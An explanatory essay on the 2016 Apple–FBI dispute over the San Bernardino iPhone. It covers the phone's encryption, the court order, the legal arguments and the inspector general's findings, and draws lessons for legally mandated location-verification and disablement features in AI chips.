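# The Apple–FBI encryption dispute and what it implies for governance features in AI chips

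## The San Bernardino case and the software the FBI asked for

The Apple–FBI encryption dispute was a legal fight in February and March 2016 over one locked iPhone. Syed Rizwan Farook, one of two people who carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone for work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a warrant to search it but could not get past the passcode. A federal court ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode quickly. Apple refused. After about six weeks, an outside company opened the phone, and the government dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

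People still cite the case as a clear example of compelled access, which is a government's legal demand that a vendor (the company that designs and sells a device and supplies its software) help it reach data that the product protects. Apple argued that other governments would demand whatever it built for the US government, that attackers would target it, and that customers would stop trusting the company. The same arguments are relevant to a newer request that makers of AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) build in ways to check a chip's location or switch it off. Whether the arguments hold for chips depends a good deal on exactly what the FBI asked Apple to make, which neither side fully described in public.

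### The attack, the phone and the iCloud password

On 2 December 2015 Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino. They injured 22 others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), though the department's inspector general later put the number at 17. Both attackers died in a shoot-out with police that day. They had already destroyed their personal phones.

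The next day agents searched a black Lexus outside Farook's home and found an iPhone 5c, switched off, in the centre console. The San Bernardino County Department of Public Health owned the phone, had issued it to Farook, and readily agreed to the search. The county had begun to install a system for managing its phones remotely, which might have let its staff unlock this one without the passcode. But *Supplemental Declaration of Christopher Pluhar* (Pluhar, 2016), by the FBI agent who supervised the first examination, explains that nobody had yet put the necessary app on the phone.

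That left iCloud, Apple's online storage service, where an iPhone can save copies of its contents. On 6 December county staff, under Pluhar's direction, changed the password to the phone's iCloud account. Apple had already preserved the account's contents, but one of its lawyers had told Pluhar that handing them over under a warrant would take an unknown amount of time. With the new password, investigators restored two backups onto spare iPhones the same day. The newer one dated from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack.

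The password change seemed to stop the phone from backing itself up, since a phone needs the current account password to do so and this one no longer had it. Prosecutors conceded in a footnote to their February motion that the reset had ruled out a fresh automatic backup. They also said the phone's owner had reset the password in the hours after the attack, but Pluhar swore that it happened four days after the attack, at the FBI's direction. By 10 March prosecutors had changed their position on the backup. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), they said it was untrue that the reset had closed off this route, because a forced backup would have failed anyway.

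The evidence for the later position is fairly good. *Declaration of Stacey Perino* (Perino, 2016) describes tests in which FBI engineers restarted two iPhones inside a chamber that blocks radio signals and left them there overnight without entering a passcode. The engineers detected no Wi-Fi signal. Agents had found Farook's phone switched off, so it would not have joined a home or office network to back itself up. Account logs also suggest that Farook changed the password on 22 October, and the restored settings showed backups turned off for mail, photos and notes. The FBI therefore probably lost no data through the reset, but it did lose some credibility, because Apple could tell the court that investigators had closed off a way to get the data without new software.

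### What protected the data

Encryption uses a long secret number, called a key, to turn readable data into unreadable data that only someone with the key can turn back. On an iPhone 5c, the key depends on the user's passcode and a 256-bit number called the UID, which the manufacturer fuses into the phone's processor. Software can use the UID to compute keys but cannot read it, and Apple keeps no record of it.

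The UID is a 256-bit number with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess. An attacker therefore has to try each passcode on the phone itself. Copying the phone's encrypted contents to a fast computer and trying billions of passcodes there would fail, because the copy would lack the UID and even the correct passcode can't decrypt the data without it.

But the passcode was weak. When Pluhar's team switched the phone on, it showed a number pad and four blank spaces, so there were only 10,000 possible codes. Apple knew many customers would choose codes this short, so it added protections to compensate.

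The phone makes the user wait after wrong guesses, and the wait grows. In 2016 it reached an hour, and at that rate trying 10,000 codes takes about 417 days. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, part of its current security guide, gives a steeper schedule for today's phones, with the wait rising from one minute after the fourth wrong attempt to eight hours after the ninth. After the tenth, the phone stops accepting codes until someone connects it to a computer.

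The user can also set the phone to erase itself after ten consecutive wrong passcodes. On Farook's phone, this would have destroyed key material. The encrypted files would have stayed in memory, but nobody, including the FBI and Apple, could ever have read them. Agents had to allow for the possibility that this setting was on. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, which was too low to justify risking the only copy of the evidence.

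There was a humbler obstacle too. Someone had to type each code on the screen by hand.

### The three functions in the order

On 16 February 2016 the government asked Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym for an order against Apple and got it the same day, without Apple present. The request relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful orders, in this case the search warrant. Apple had five business days to object if it thought complying would be unreasonably burdensome.

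The security firm Trail of Bits went through the order's text the next day. As Trail of Bits' *Apple can comply with the FBI court order* (2016) sets it out, Apple's help had to achieve three things, each matching one of the obstacles above:

1. bypass or disable the automatic erasure, whether or not Farook had turned it on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, instead of by hand;
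3. make sure the phone's software added no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself takes.

The order required Apple to disable its own safeguards against passcode guessing so that the FBI could guess the passcode itself. It did not require Apple to decrypt anything or find the passcode.

The order also suggested that Apple could comply by supplying a "Software Image File", a stripped-down piece of system software that would run from the phone's working memory and leave the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged. The file would be loaded through Device Firmware Upgrade mode, in which an iPhone accepts new firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware) over a cable. The FBI could load the file at a government site, or Apple could keep the phone and the file on its own premises and let the FBI submit passcode guesses remotely.

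With the artificial delays removed, the only remaining limit on guessing speed is the time the phone takes to turn a passcode into a key. Apple made this calculation slow by having the phone repeat the same steps many times, so each attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. Gruber (2016), a writer on Apple's products, quoted that figure from Apple's security guide as it stood at the time of the order, and Apple still publishes the same figure. At that rate, the phone can test 12.5 codes a second, and trying every four-digit code takes 10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds. On average, a search succeeds halfway through.

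| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 6 lower-case letters and digits | 36⁶, about 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 digits | 10 billion | 25 years | 13 years |

These are the fastest times the hardware allows, and people closer to the case gave more cautious estimates. Trail of Bits estimated half an hour for a four-digit code, and Perino told the court that testing all 10,000 would likely take less than a day, depending on how Apple set up the software. The 80-millisecond figure has some support from outside Apple. MacRumors' *iPhone Cracking Methods Like GrayKey Box Can Guess a Six-Digit Password* (2018) reported an average of 11 hours for six digits with GrayKey, a commercial device for unlocking phones, which matches the calculation.

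The table also shows how limited the requested tool was. It would almost certainly have opened Farook's phone within a day. It would have been nearly useless against a passcode of ten random digits, and Apple could have done nothing about that, because the remaining delay comes from the calculation on the chip. The FBI wanted a way past the protections that Apple had put around weak passcodes, which was valuable because most people have weak passcodes.

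### Why the FBI needed Apple's signature

The FBI could not make the tool itself, even though it employs programmers and code for guessing iPhone passcodes already existed, because an iPhone will only start up with software that Apple has signed.

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically related numbers. The private key stays secret, and the public key can go to anyone. Perino explained the scheme to the court with the traditional Alice and Bob. Alice applies her private key to a message and gets a signature. Bob applies her public key to the signature and gets the message back:

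Signature = D_private(Message)

E_public(Signature) = Message

Here D and E are operations that undo each other. If Bob's result matches the message he received, the message came from someone holding Alice's private key, and nobody altered it on the way. Working out the private key from the public one is not practically possible.

Apple uses the same idea for software. It marks software as its own by signing it with a secret private key, called a signing key. Every iPhone holds the matching public key in memory that the factory writes once and no software can change. When the phone switches on, the first code to run comes from that same memory. It checks Apple's signature on the next piece of software before loading it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the core of the operating system. If any check fails, startup stops. Apple calls this sequence the chain of trust.

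The permanent memory of the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, the first link in the chain of startup checks, contained a bug that let anyone load unsigned software at startup. Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-forensics equipment, had a tool that Perino believed used this bug, and the FBI built one that did. Both tools loaded a small program into working memory and guessed passcodes without triggering the delays or the erasure, because the operating system that enforced them wasn't running. The software the court ordered in 2016 was very nearly the same. Apple fixed the bug with the iPhone 4S in 2011, so the method stopped working on new phones.

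The passcode-guessing code still worked on newer devices. FBI engineers tried an open-source version on an iPhone 6 Plus that they had already unlocked and jailbroken, meaning they had exploited a flaw to make it run unsigned code. After minor changes, it recovered the passcode without delays. It also ran on an iPad with a newer operating system, but the delays came back and the device would probably have erased itself. So the tool for Farook's phone needed some engineering, in particular changes to the core of the operating system. But the only thing the FBI could not produce was Apple's signature, and it could not use a jailbreak to avoid needing one, because every known jailbreak for the 5c required the phone to be unlocked first.

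Prosecutors could have asked for the signing key, but they said in a footnote to their March filing that they had not because they expected Apple to like that even less. They added that if Apple preferred, it could hand over the source code and the key, which might save its programmers some work. Though phrased as an offer, this reads more like a threat, because whoever holds the key can make software that any iPhone will accept.

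### Tying the software to one phone

The order required Apple to code the file with a unique identifier so that it would run only on Farook's phone. Apple already does something similar every time someone updates an iPhone.

Each phone has a 64-bit identifier, the ECID, set in its hardware at manufacture. It is separate from the UID and is not secret. During an update, the phone sends Apple's server its ECID, a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of each piece of software it is about to install, and a random number for one-time use. The server signs a package containing all of these and sends it back. The phone then checks that the signature is valid and that the ECID in the package is its own. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old approval. If someone changes the ECID in the package to use it on another phone, the contents no longer match the signature and the second phone rejects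 it.

As a further safeguard, Perino proposed that the program itself read the ECID of the phone it was running on and quit if the ECID was wrong.

The government described the finished file accurately. A copy stolen from Apple's offices would not have opened anyone else's iPhone unless the thief also had Apple's signing key or a flaw that let unsigned code run. But the restriction depended on Apple's signature, and Apple could sign as many versions as it liked. Once its engineers had written and tested the tool for Farook's phone, they could have adapted it for another 5c by changing one number and signing it again. The restriction therefore would not have prevented Apple, or anyone who could compel Apple, from using the tool on other 5c phones.

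### Phones with a separate security processor

The 5c was an old design by 2016. Apple's phones from the A7 processor onward have had a Secure Enclave, a small separate computer that controls access to the encryption keys. It keeps its own count of wrong guesses and imposes delays, which the main operating system cannot override.

A modified operating system alone would not remove delays enforced by the Secure Enclave, but Apple could also update the Enclave's own firmware, so owners of newer phones were not safe from this kind of order. Trail of Bits initially assumed that such an update would wipe the Enclave's data. It withdrew that claim within days, noting that Apple had already used one to lengthen the delays on existing phones without any of them losing data. *Decrypting an iPhone for the FBI* (Schneier, 2016) corrected the same misunderstanding, explaining that all iPhones at that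 time would accept new software without the passcode, provided Apple had signed it.

So for a newer phone, Apple would have had to produce two signed updates, one for the operating system and one for the Secure Enclave, which is more work but of the same kind. The separate processor did make attacks harder for outsiders, since a flaw in the operating system alone no longer gets them past the delays, but Apple could still remove the delays itself. A vendor that can replace the software enforcing a protection without the owner's passcode can remove that protection, and a court can at least try to order it to.

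### Cook's letter and the size of the job

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, replied publicly on the day of the order with *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). He wrote that Apple had given the FBI the data it held and made engineers available to advise, but that the government now wanted "something we consider too dangerous to create". He called it a backdoor, meaning a way past a product's normal security, and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. He also warned about the precedent and about the tool falling into the wrong hands.

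In their motion of 19 February, prosecutors rejected the word "backdoor" and pointed out that Apple could keep the software in its custody and destroy it afterwards. They said the order covered a single phone whose user was dead and whose owner had consented, and they argued that Apple was objecting mainly to protect its brand.

Complying would have left Apple with tested code and a routine for producing more files like the one the FBI wanted. Cook's comparison to a master key describes that code and routine better than it describes the file itself, which only one phone would run. Cook wrote that "the technique could be used over and over again", but the government's lawyers answered as if he had been writing about the file.

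Apple filed its formal motion to throw out the order on 25 February and included an estimate of the work required to comply. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), six to ten engineers would have to spend a substantial part of their time for two to four weeks writing and documenting new code, developing encryption procedures, running quality tests and logging the whole process. Apple said that if more orders followed, it would need permanent staff in what amounted to a hacking department.

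The U.S. Department of Justice was willing to accept these numbers. In its reply of 10 March, it compared them with Apple's more than 100,000 employees and annual revenue of over $200 billion, and repeated its offer to pay reasonable costs. It noted that Apple had for years extracted data from older locked iPhones under court orders without objecting or asking for money, and that in the first half of 2015 the company had handled 27,000 law-enforcement requests about devices. It also suspected that Apple had inflated its estimate by including the work of making the software fit for "consumer interaction", which a program that only tests passcodes in a laboratory doesn't need.

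The government was right on the narrow question of labour. Even Apple's upper estimate was 40 person-weeks, less than a year of one engineer's time. The worry about a permanent department was more serious, but it depended on how many orders would follow, and the two sides disagreed about whether a judge could consider future orders at all. Apple's more important objections were not about labour. Apple (2016) filed its last brief on 15 March, a week before the hearing, with new statements from its software chief, Craig Federighi, and from Erik Neuenschwander, who had supplied the estimate.

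### The cancelled hearing

The hearing was due on 22 March. In their 10 March filing, prosecutors had told the judge that undisputed evidence showed the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. Six days later, an outside company told the FBI that it might have a way. The company demonstrated the technique to the bureau's leadership on 20 March, and the next day the government asked to delay the hearing. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple. According to Choi's (2017) case summary, Judge Pym vacated the order on 29 March.

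The FBI has not officially named the company. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the tool worked on the 5c and older models but not newer ones, and later indicated it had cost more than $1.3 million. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that hackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the phone's software to get around the ten-guess limit, and in 2021 it identified the firm as Azimuth Security, of Australia. If the Post's reporting is right, the FBI was able to guess a short passcode without erasing the phone's data, as the order would have let it do.

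The Los Angeles Times reported in 2018 that the FBI had found only work-related information on the phone and nothing about the plot. This account relies on what the government has said, since nobody outside it has examined the data. Farook had destroyed his personal phone, so it isn't surprising that he left little on the one that belonged to his employer. The FBI could not have known this in advance, and it had grounds to look. Phone records showed that Farook had used this phone to contact Malik between July and November 2015, and the iCloud data showed contact with people he later killed.

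### How hard the FBI had looked

The government's case against Apple depended on the FBI having no way into the phone without Apple's help. Within days of the government's last filing, that turned out to be false, which raised the question of whether the FBI had known of another way all along. Amy Hess, the senior FBI official over the technical division, pressed the question. She was worried that she and Comey might have misinformed Congress.

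*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, cleared the FBI of lying. It found no evidence that the bureau had a working method for unlocking the phone when Comey testified on 9 February and 1 March, or when prosecutors first went to court, but it did find that the bureau had not looked very hard for one.

The FBI's Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which recovers evidence from devices, mostly for criminal cases, had charge of Farook's phone. The Remote Operations Unit, in the same division, develops ways of breaking into computers and phones and works largely on national security. The first unit left the search for a way into the phone to a single senior engineer, who asked around informally and kept no record. The unit's chief asked the engineer only whether he had checked with "everybody", and the engineer said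 he had. The chief could not later say whether "everybody" included anyone in the Remote Operations Unit, and he did not take it to include the outside companies that supply the FBI with tools for breaking into devices.

The chief of the Remote Operations Unit told investigators that nobody had asked for his help. He had understood for years that his classified techniques were off limits in criminal cases, so he stayed out of this one even after hearing about Comey's testimony on 9 February. He started calling companies only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, where a section chief asked whether anyone had any kind of solution. He already knew that one company was almost 90 percent of the way to getting into phones of this exact model and operating system but had put the project aside, and he asked it to finish. The government went to court on 16 February, and the company was ready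 on 16 March.

The first unit's chief admitted to investigators that he was frustrated when the solution arrived, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. He had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess had come to suspect that the chief knew of a method and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found only that he may not have been interested in every possible solution, and had concentrated on unclassified techniques that the FBI or its partners already had and could disclose in court.

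The FBI accepted the recommendation to coordinate better, replaced the leadership of the units involved and began a reorganisation. But it told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that nothing it did or failed to do had caused a delay, because the company said it had developed the method unprompted. The inspector general was not persuaded. The Remote Operations chief and his supervisor had both described a request made to the company about a month before it came forward, which fitted with the other unit chief's annoyance that his colleague had sped the work up. On either version, someone at the FBI knew that a way in was nearly finished when prosecutors told a judge that only Apple could provide one, but the prosecutors did not.

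## What a government can demand of a vendor, and how a vendor can refuse

Judge Pym withdrew her order without deciding whether she had the power to make it. Governments ask vendors for several kinds of help, and a company that must give one kind may be free to refuse another. Much of the argument in 2016 was about which kind the FBI wanted.

### Four demands

The demands in this table run from narrowest to broadest, starting with data the vendor already has and ending with the design of everything it sells. The chip examples are illustrative, and some describe features that chips may not yet have.

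| Demand | Example from phones | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over data the vendor holds | Account data Apple held on Farook | Records of who bought which chips |
| 2. Use an ability the vendor already has | Unlocking iPhones with older software | Declining to renew a licence that a chip needs to run |
| 3. Write new software for one device | The San Bernardino order | Special firmware for one smuggled server |
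| 4. Design every unit so that access or control is possible | The UK notice to Apple | Location verification or disablement in every exported chip |

Apple met the first demand routinely, and for years it met the second. It could bypass the passcode on iPhones running iOS 7 or earlier, and it had done so under court orders at least 70 times, according to a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*, Orenstein, 2016). Apple usually told investigators that it would unlock the phone once a court ordered it to, and it sent them the technical wording to put in the order.

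The San Bernardino order was a demand of the third kind, since Apple had no tool for Farook's phone and would have had to write one. The UK's 2025 notice about encrypted iCloud backups belongs in the fourth row, as does the Chip Security Act, the US bill that would make vendors equip the AI chips they export with a way to detect diversion.

Once a vendor has met one of the higher demands, the lower ones are easier to impose. Neuenschwander, the Apple engineer, told the court that adapting the FBI's software to a second phone would probably take only minutes. The next order would therefore have been a demand of the second kind, and Apple could hardly have objected that the software was difficult to write, since it would already exist. Similarly, if every AI chip can report its location, a government that wants to locate a particular batch only has to ask for data. If the vendor can switch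 off any chip remotely, a government that orders it to switch off one customer's chips is asking it to use an ability it already has.

The scale measures how much work the vendor has to do, which can be a poor guide to how much power the government gains. Handing over its signing key would take Apple almost no work, yet it would give a government far more power than any single tool would. When U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors raised that possibility in March 2016, they cited the case of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that a court had penalised for withholding a comparable key.

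### The 1977 test

Plenty of law supports the first demand. For the second and third, prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, which sets three conditions. An order must aid the court's jurisdiction, meaning that it helps the court do something it already has authority to do. It must be "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose, and it must be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". An order that helps agents carry out a search warrant meets the first two conditions fairly easily, so the dispute was about the third. A judge may refuse to issue an order even when it meets all three.

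The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977) guides judges on when to refuse to order a company to help the government. FBI agents who suspected an illegal gambling business at a New York address wanted to attach pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials, to two of its lines. Based on an FBI affidavit, a judge authorised the devices and ordered the phone company to help install them. The company refused part of that help, and the agents could not find a place to attach the devices themselves without alerting the suspects. The company challenged the order and lost.

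The justices considered how close the phone company was to the case, how heavy a burden the order put on it, and whether the FBI needed its help. The gamblers were using the company's lines. The company was a regulated utility that already used pen registers to check bills and catch fraud, and it would be paid for the small amount of work the order required. The FBI had no other way to install the devices unnoticed. All of this favoured the FBI, and in 2016 the FBI and Apple argued over how closely Apple resembled the phone company.

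**Closeness.** The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple's control over its software connected it closely to the case. An iPhone runs only software Apple has signed, Apple keeps sending it updates long after the sale, and Farook's phone had been in contact with Apple's servers as late as October 2015. The department considered Apple closer to the case than the phone company had been, because the phone company had not placed its wires to keep the police out.

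Apple replied that it did not own the phone, could not read it, and had no connection to a crime that was already over, whereas the phone company's lines had been carrying a crime in progress. Apple also pointed out that the prosecutors' theory would tie any manufacturer that maintains a connection to its products to whatever its customers do with them. That is a fair objection to the theory's breadth, but it would not reassure a chipmaker much, because a vendor that signs its chips' firmware and supplies updates for years has the same kind of lasting control that prosecutors used against Apple.

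The two sides had already argued about how much engineering time compliance would take, but whether a court had ever made a company write code was a harder question. Prosecutors said one had, citing *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. The order in that case required a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. The Ninth Circuit upheld it despite the company's complaints about the burden on its staff and equipment.

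Apple checked the case record and found that the "programming" consisted of a technician typing at a teletypewriter. In a similar case from 1979, the programming took less than a minute. Both phone companies already traced calls for their own purposes, such as finding faults. Both cases involved demands of the second kind, so Apple was right that the government had no precedent under the Act for the third. The *Mountain Bell* judges had also warned that their holding was narrow.

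The parties also disagreed about whether the judge could consider the burden of later orders. Prosecutors noted that in 1977 the Supreme Court knew the phone company would face more requests for pen registers, and still considered only the burden of the order before it. Apple answered that the *Mountain Bell* court had weighed the risk of malfunctions from one trace together with the risk from others. The precedents can support either view. But Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases, which helped Apple by making it hard to describe the later orders as speculation.

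**Necessity.** Apple quoted the Supreme Court's remark that there was "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance in the phone company's case without the company's help, and argued that the FBI had not shown it needed Apple's help in the same way to get into Farook's phone. Prosecutors replied that nothing showed the agents in the earlier case had searched the whole federal government for an alternative. They were probably right that the All Writs Act does not require absolute necessity, but their fallback claim that the FBI had no other way in proved wrong within days.

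### The Brooklyn ruling

During the California case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein was considering a similar request in Brooklyn. Drug Enforcement Administration agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer, in June 2014. They waited more than a year to request a warrant to search it, then could not get past the passcode. In October 2015 prosecutors asked Orenstein to order Apple to help.

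Prosecutors had asked for the order without giving Apple a chance to object, and Apple had told the agents it would comply with one. Orenstein declined to sign until he had heard from the company. When he invited Apple to argue the law, it said the All Writs Act did not give him the power to issue the order. Feng pleaded guilty at the end of October, but prosecutors kept seeking the order, saying they were still investigating other people in the conspiracy.

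Orenstein refused the request on 29 February 2016, thirteen days after Judge Pym granted the San Bernardino order. Feng's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could already unlock it. Orenstein was therefore rejecting a demand of the second kind, for help that Apple could already give and had given some 70 times without complaint. If his reasoning was right, the San Bernardino order could not stand, because it required Apple to write new software.

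Orenstein would have decided each of the 1977 factors for Apple. Prosecutors had argued that Apple was close to the case because Feng only licensed the phone's software, and the licence forbade him to sell or redistribute it. Orenstein replied that Feng had sold methamphetamine, not the software. He added that more and more products contain licensed software, so this reasoning would eventually let the government compel the maker of almost any product to help it.

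Orenstein accepted that unlocking one old phone would be little trouble for Apple. But in weighing the burden he also counted the 70 past orders and the dozen cases then pending, and he thought a company could be burdened by having to act against its convictions. He asked prosecutors whether, on their view, a court could make a drug company supply drugs for lethal injections over its conscientious objection. They had no ready answer at the hearing, and later wrote only that it would depend on the facts. Orenstein took this as a reason to think their theory had no limit.

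Orenstein found that the government had not shown it needed Apple's help. In another case a few months earlier, prosecutors in the same district had said that Homeland Security had a tool for getting past iPhone passcodes. In Feng's case, they first said that agents could not get past the passcode without Apple, and then that it depended on the device and that the tool might trigger the phone's erase function. The last account may well have been true, but Orenstein concluded that he could not rely on any of the government's conflicting statements.

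### Should Congress decide?

Orenstein refused mainly because he thought the decision belonged to Congress. He read "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" to mean more than "not forbidden". He wrote that under the government's reading, a judge could grant this power the day after every member of both houses voted against a bill granting it, because rejecting a bill does not prohibit what it proposed. He thought that reading would let judges exercise legislative power that the Constitution gives to Congress.

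Apple made the same argument in California. It cited a 1994 wiretap law that requires phone carriers to assist the police but exempts "information services" and does not let agencies dictate designs. Apple argued that Congress had deliberately left out companies like it. It could also point to officials' own statements. On the day prosecutors filed the Brooklyn application, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation. Two months earlier, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer had written to colleagues that Congress was hostile to such legislation but that its mood "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". The Washington Post obtained the email, and Apple quoted it. In March 2016, Comey testified that the courts could not resolve the conflict between privacy and public safety.

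This is convincing as a view about who should decide. A judge ruling on one phone is badly placed to weigh the security of every other phone, and prosecutors kept insisting that she should not try.

Orenstein's argument is weaker as a reading of the statute. Congress had passed nothing either way. His account of the legislative history includes three bills from 2015 that would have forbidden orders like this one, and those also failed. The government also had support from a 1966 Supreme Court decision, involving the Federal Trade Commission, that refused to infer from unpassed bills that Congress had cut back the courts' power under the All Writs Act. Orenstein did not discuss that decision. Apple argued that the case concerned the commission's powers rather than the courts', which does not fit well with what the justices wrote. An appeals court could reasonably have ruled for either side.

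Neither case reached an appeals court. Magistrate judges are the lowest-ranking federal judges, and their rulings do not bind anyone in later cases. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* records that the government asked a district judge, Margo Brodie, to review Orenstein's decision on 7 March. On 22 April it told her that someone had supplied the passcode, and three days later she denied the application as moot. The California case had also become moot in March. A court can only rule on a live dispute, and a dispute about access to a phone ends once somebody unlocks the phone. The government could also choose when to stop looking for another way in, which gave it some control over which cases lasted long enough to reach an appeals court.

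### Code as speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, a defence that did not depend on Congress. The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them, and Apple argued that writing software is a form of speech. Programmers choose a language, a structure and a way of solving the problem, and they write comments explaining their work. Apple also said that it had taken a public position in favour of privacy when it designed its phones, that the government wanted it to write code expressing the opposite view, and that signing this code would mean endorsing something it considered dangerous.

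The idea that code is speech has some support in case law. EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*, a summary by a privacy group that backed Apple, traces it to *Bernstein*, a lawsuit over US export controls on encryption software, in which a district court held that the controls burdened a researcher's freedom of speech. But that researcher wanted to share his work and the government was stopping him, whereas Apple did not want to write the code the government demanded, and nobody outside the company would have read it. Prosecutors stressed this difference and said Apple could name its variables and word its comments however it liked, provided the software worked. They also noted that courts compel speech from every witness who receives a subpoena, and that Apple had once asked a court to make Samsung produce its source code.

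Both sides quoted the same 2001 appeals decision. Apple cited it to argue that code conveying information is speech, and prosecutors cited it to argue that what code does when it runs is not. The San Bernardino order concerned only what the code would do, so the government seems to have had the better argument. If every legal duty to write code were compelled speech, as Apple's position implies, emissions rules would also be in doubt, because carmakers write software to meet them. Apple's argument about signing the code is weaker still, because only Farook's phone would have checked the signature.

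Apple also argued that forcing its engineers to spend weeks on work they objected to would deny them due process. Prosecutors called this ludicrous, and it was the weakest part of Apple's case. Judge Pym ruled on neither claim.

### What a chipmaker could still argue

If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, most of Apple's legal arguments would not help a chipmaker resist it. Closeness, burden and necessity limit what a judge may order under the All Writs Act, but they do not apply to a duty that Congress imposes by statute. The exemptions in the 1994 law would not help either, since Congress can override an old statute with a new one. Nor could the chipmaker argue that the decision should be left to Congress, because Congress would already have made it.

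A condition in an export licence would be a little easier to attack. Officials write licence conditions under a general power from Congress, and a chipmaker could argue that this power does not let them require it to redesign its products. That argument would apply Orenstein's objection to export licensing. In practice, though, a challenge would have poor prospects. The export-control statute of 2018 shields most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, and a company that will need more licences has good reason not to sue the office that issues them.

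No statute can override the Constitution, so a chipmaker could still raise constitutional claims, but they would be weaker than Apple's. The government's best precedent on speech was a 2006 decision about law schools that had to admit military recruiters or lose federal money. Apple argued that the case was about conditions on funding. An export licence is also a conditional benefit. A chipmaker that refuses the condition can still design its chips as it pleases if it gives up the foreign sale, so it could not distinguish the case as Apple did.

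Prosecutors could also invoke the All Writs Act after the chips were built. Suppose a statute requires vendors to make chips they can disable remotely but doesn't specify who may order a chip disabled. A prosecutor in a smuggling case could then ask a judge to make the vendor switch off one defendant's chips. The vendor could already do this with little work, and perhaps nobody else could do it. Its position would be much closer to the phone company's in 1977 than Apple's ever was. To prevent such orders, a legislature would have to specify in the statute when the feature may and may not be used.

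### Four ways to refuse

A vendor that does not want to comply can go to court, withdraw the feature the government wants to access, leave the market, or redesign the product so that compliance is impossible. Apple has tried all of these except leaving the market. Lavabit, a far smaller company, went to court and then shut down.

**Litigating** worked for Apple mainly through delay. Between October 2015 and February 2016, Apple learned of nine other requests in federal courts, covering twelve devices. It objected wherever it had received an order, and by mid-February it had not unlocked any of the devices. Apple had money, well-known lawyers and, after Cook's letter, much public attention.

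Lavabit had none of these in 2013, when the FBI wanted to monitor one of its customers, later identified as Edward Snowden. Its owner, Ladar Levison, refused to surrender the private key that protected all his users' traffic. When a court ordered him to produce it, he handed over a printout in type too small to use, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a proper copy. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mostly because Levison had not raised his objections in time, so it did not decide whether the government was entitled to the key.

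Levison's company, Lavabit, later supported Apple. Judge Pym accepted a brief from Lavabit and turned down one from Intel, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. Intel, a large chipmaker, evidently thought in 2016 that it had a stake in the outcome.

A vendor can **withdraw the feature**, as Apple did in 2025 when it stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to UK customers. This avoids building a way into every customer's data, but it leaves local customers with less protection. The equivalent for a chipmaker might be to sell a weaker or simpler chip that the rule doesn't cover.

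**Leaving the market** was Lavabit's last resort. Levison gave the FBI the key but shut the service down in August 2013, so the FBI could not use it to read any more email. A government that wants a product to stay on sale may back down when the vendor threatens to leave. The threat is weaker for AI chips, at least against the exporting country, because export controls exist to stop certain sales. Officials who were prepared to block a shipment lose little if the vendor cancels it.

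**Redesigning the product** is the most thorough of the four, but it is easy to do only half of it, as Apple did at first. With iOS 8, in 2014, Apple gave up its ability to extract data from locked phones and told customers that it was "not technically feasible" to respond to warrants for such data. It later changed the wording to say that it "will not" perform extractions. This was more accurate, because the phones would still accept new Apple-signed software without the passcode. Apple could no longer meet the second demand, but it could still be made to meet the third. By March 2016, prosecutors were citing reports that Apple was working on a design that would make it impossible to comply with orders like Judge Pym's.

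### Can a chipmaker redesign its way out?

A chipmaker that signs its own firmware starts in the same position as Apple in 2016. It can change how its product behaves, so a government could order it to do so.

Storing the signing key more securely does not solve this, because the chipmaker can still use the key to sign another file. When Levison reopened Lavabit in 2017, he said he had put the new key in a tamper-resistant device from which nobody, including him, could copy it. That is a good defense against a demand for the key, but the device still has to use the key for the service to run.

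To make compliance impossible, the vendor has to give up the power to change the chip on its own. It could make the firmware unchangeable at the factory, but then it could never repair a security flaw, which is a serious drawback in a product that customers use for years. Or it could build the chip to accept an update only when the owner also approves it, perhaps with a second signature from a key that the owner holds. Apple could have protected phones in a similar way by requiring the passcode before any update. Owner approval seems feasible for data-centre chips, whose owners are companies with staff to manage keys. It would also weaken the legal case against the vendor, since prosecutors relied on Apple's exclusive control of signing to argue both that Apple was closely connected to the case and that they needed its help.

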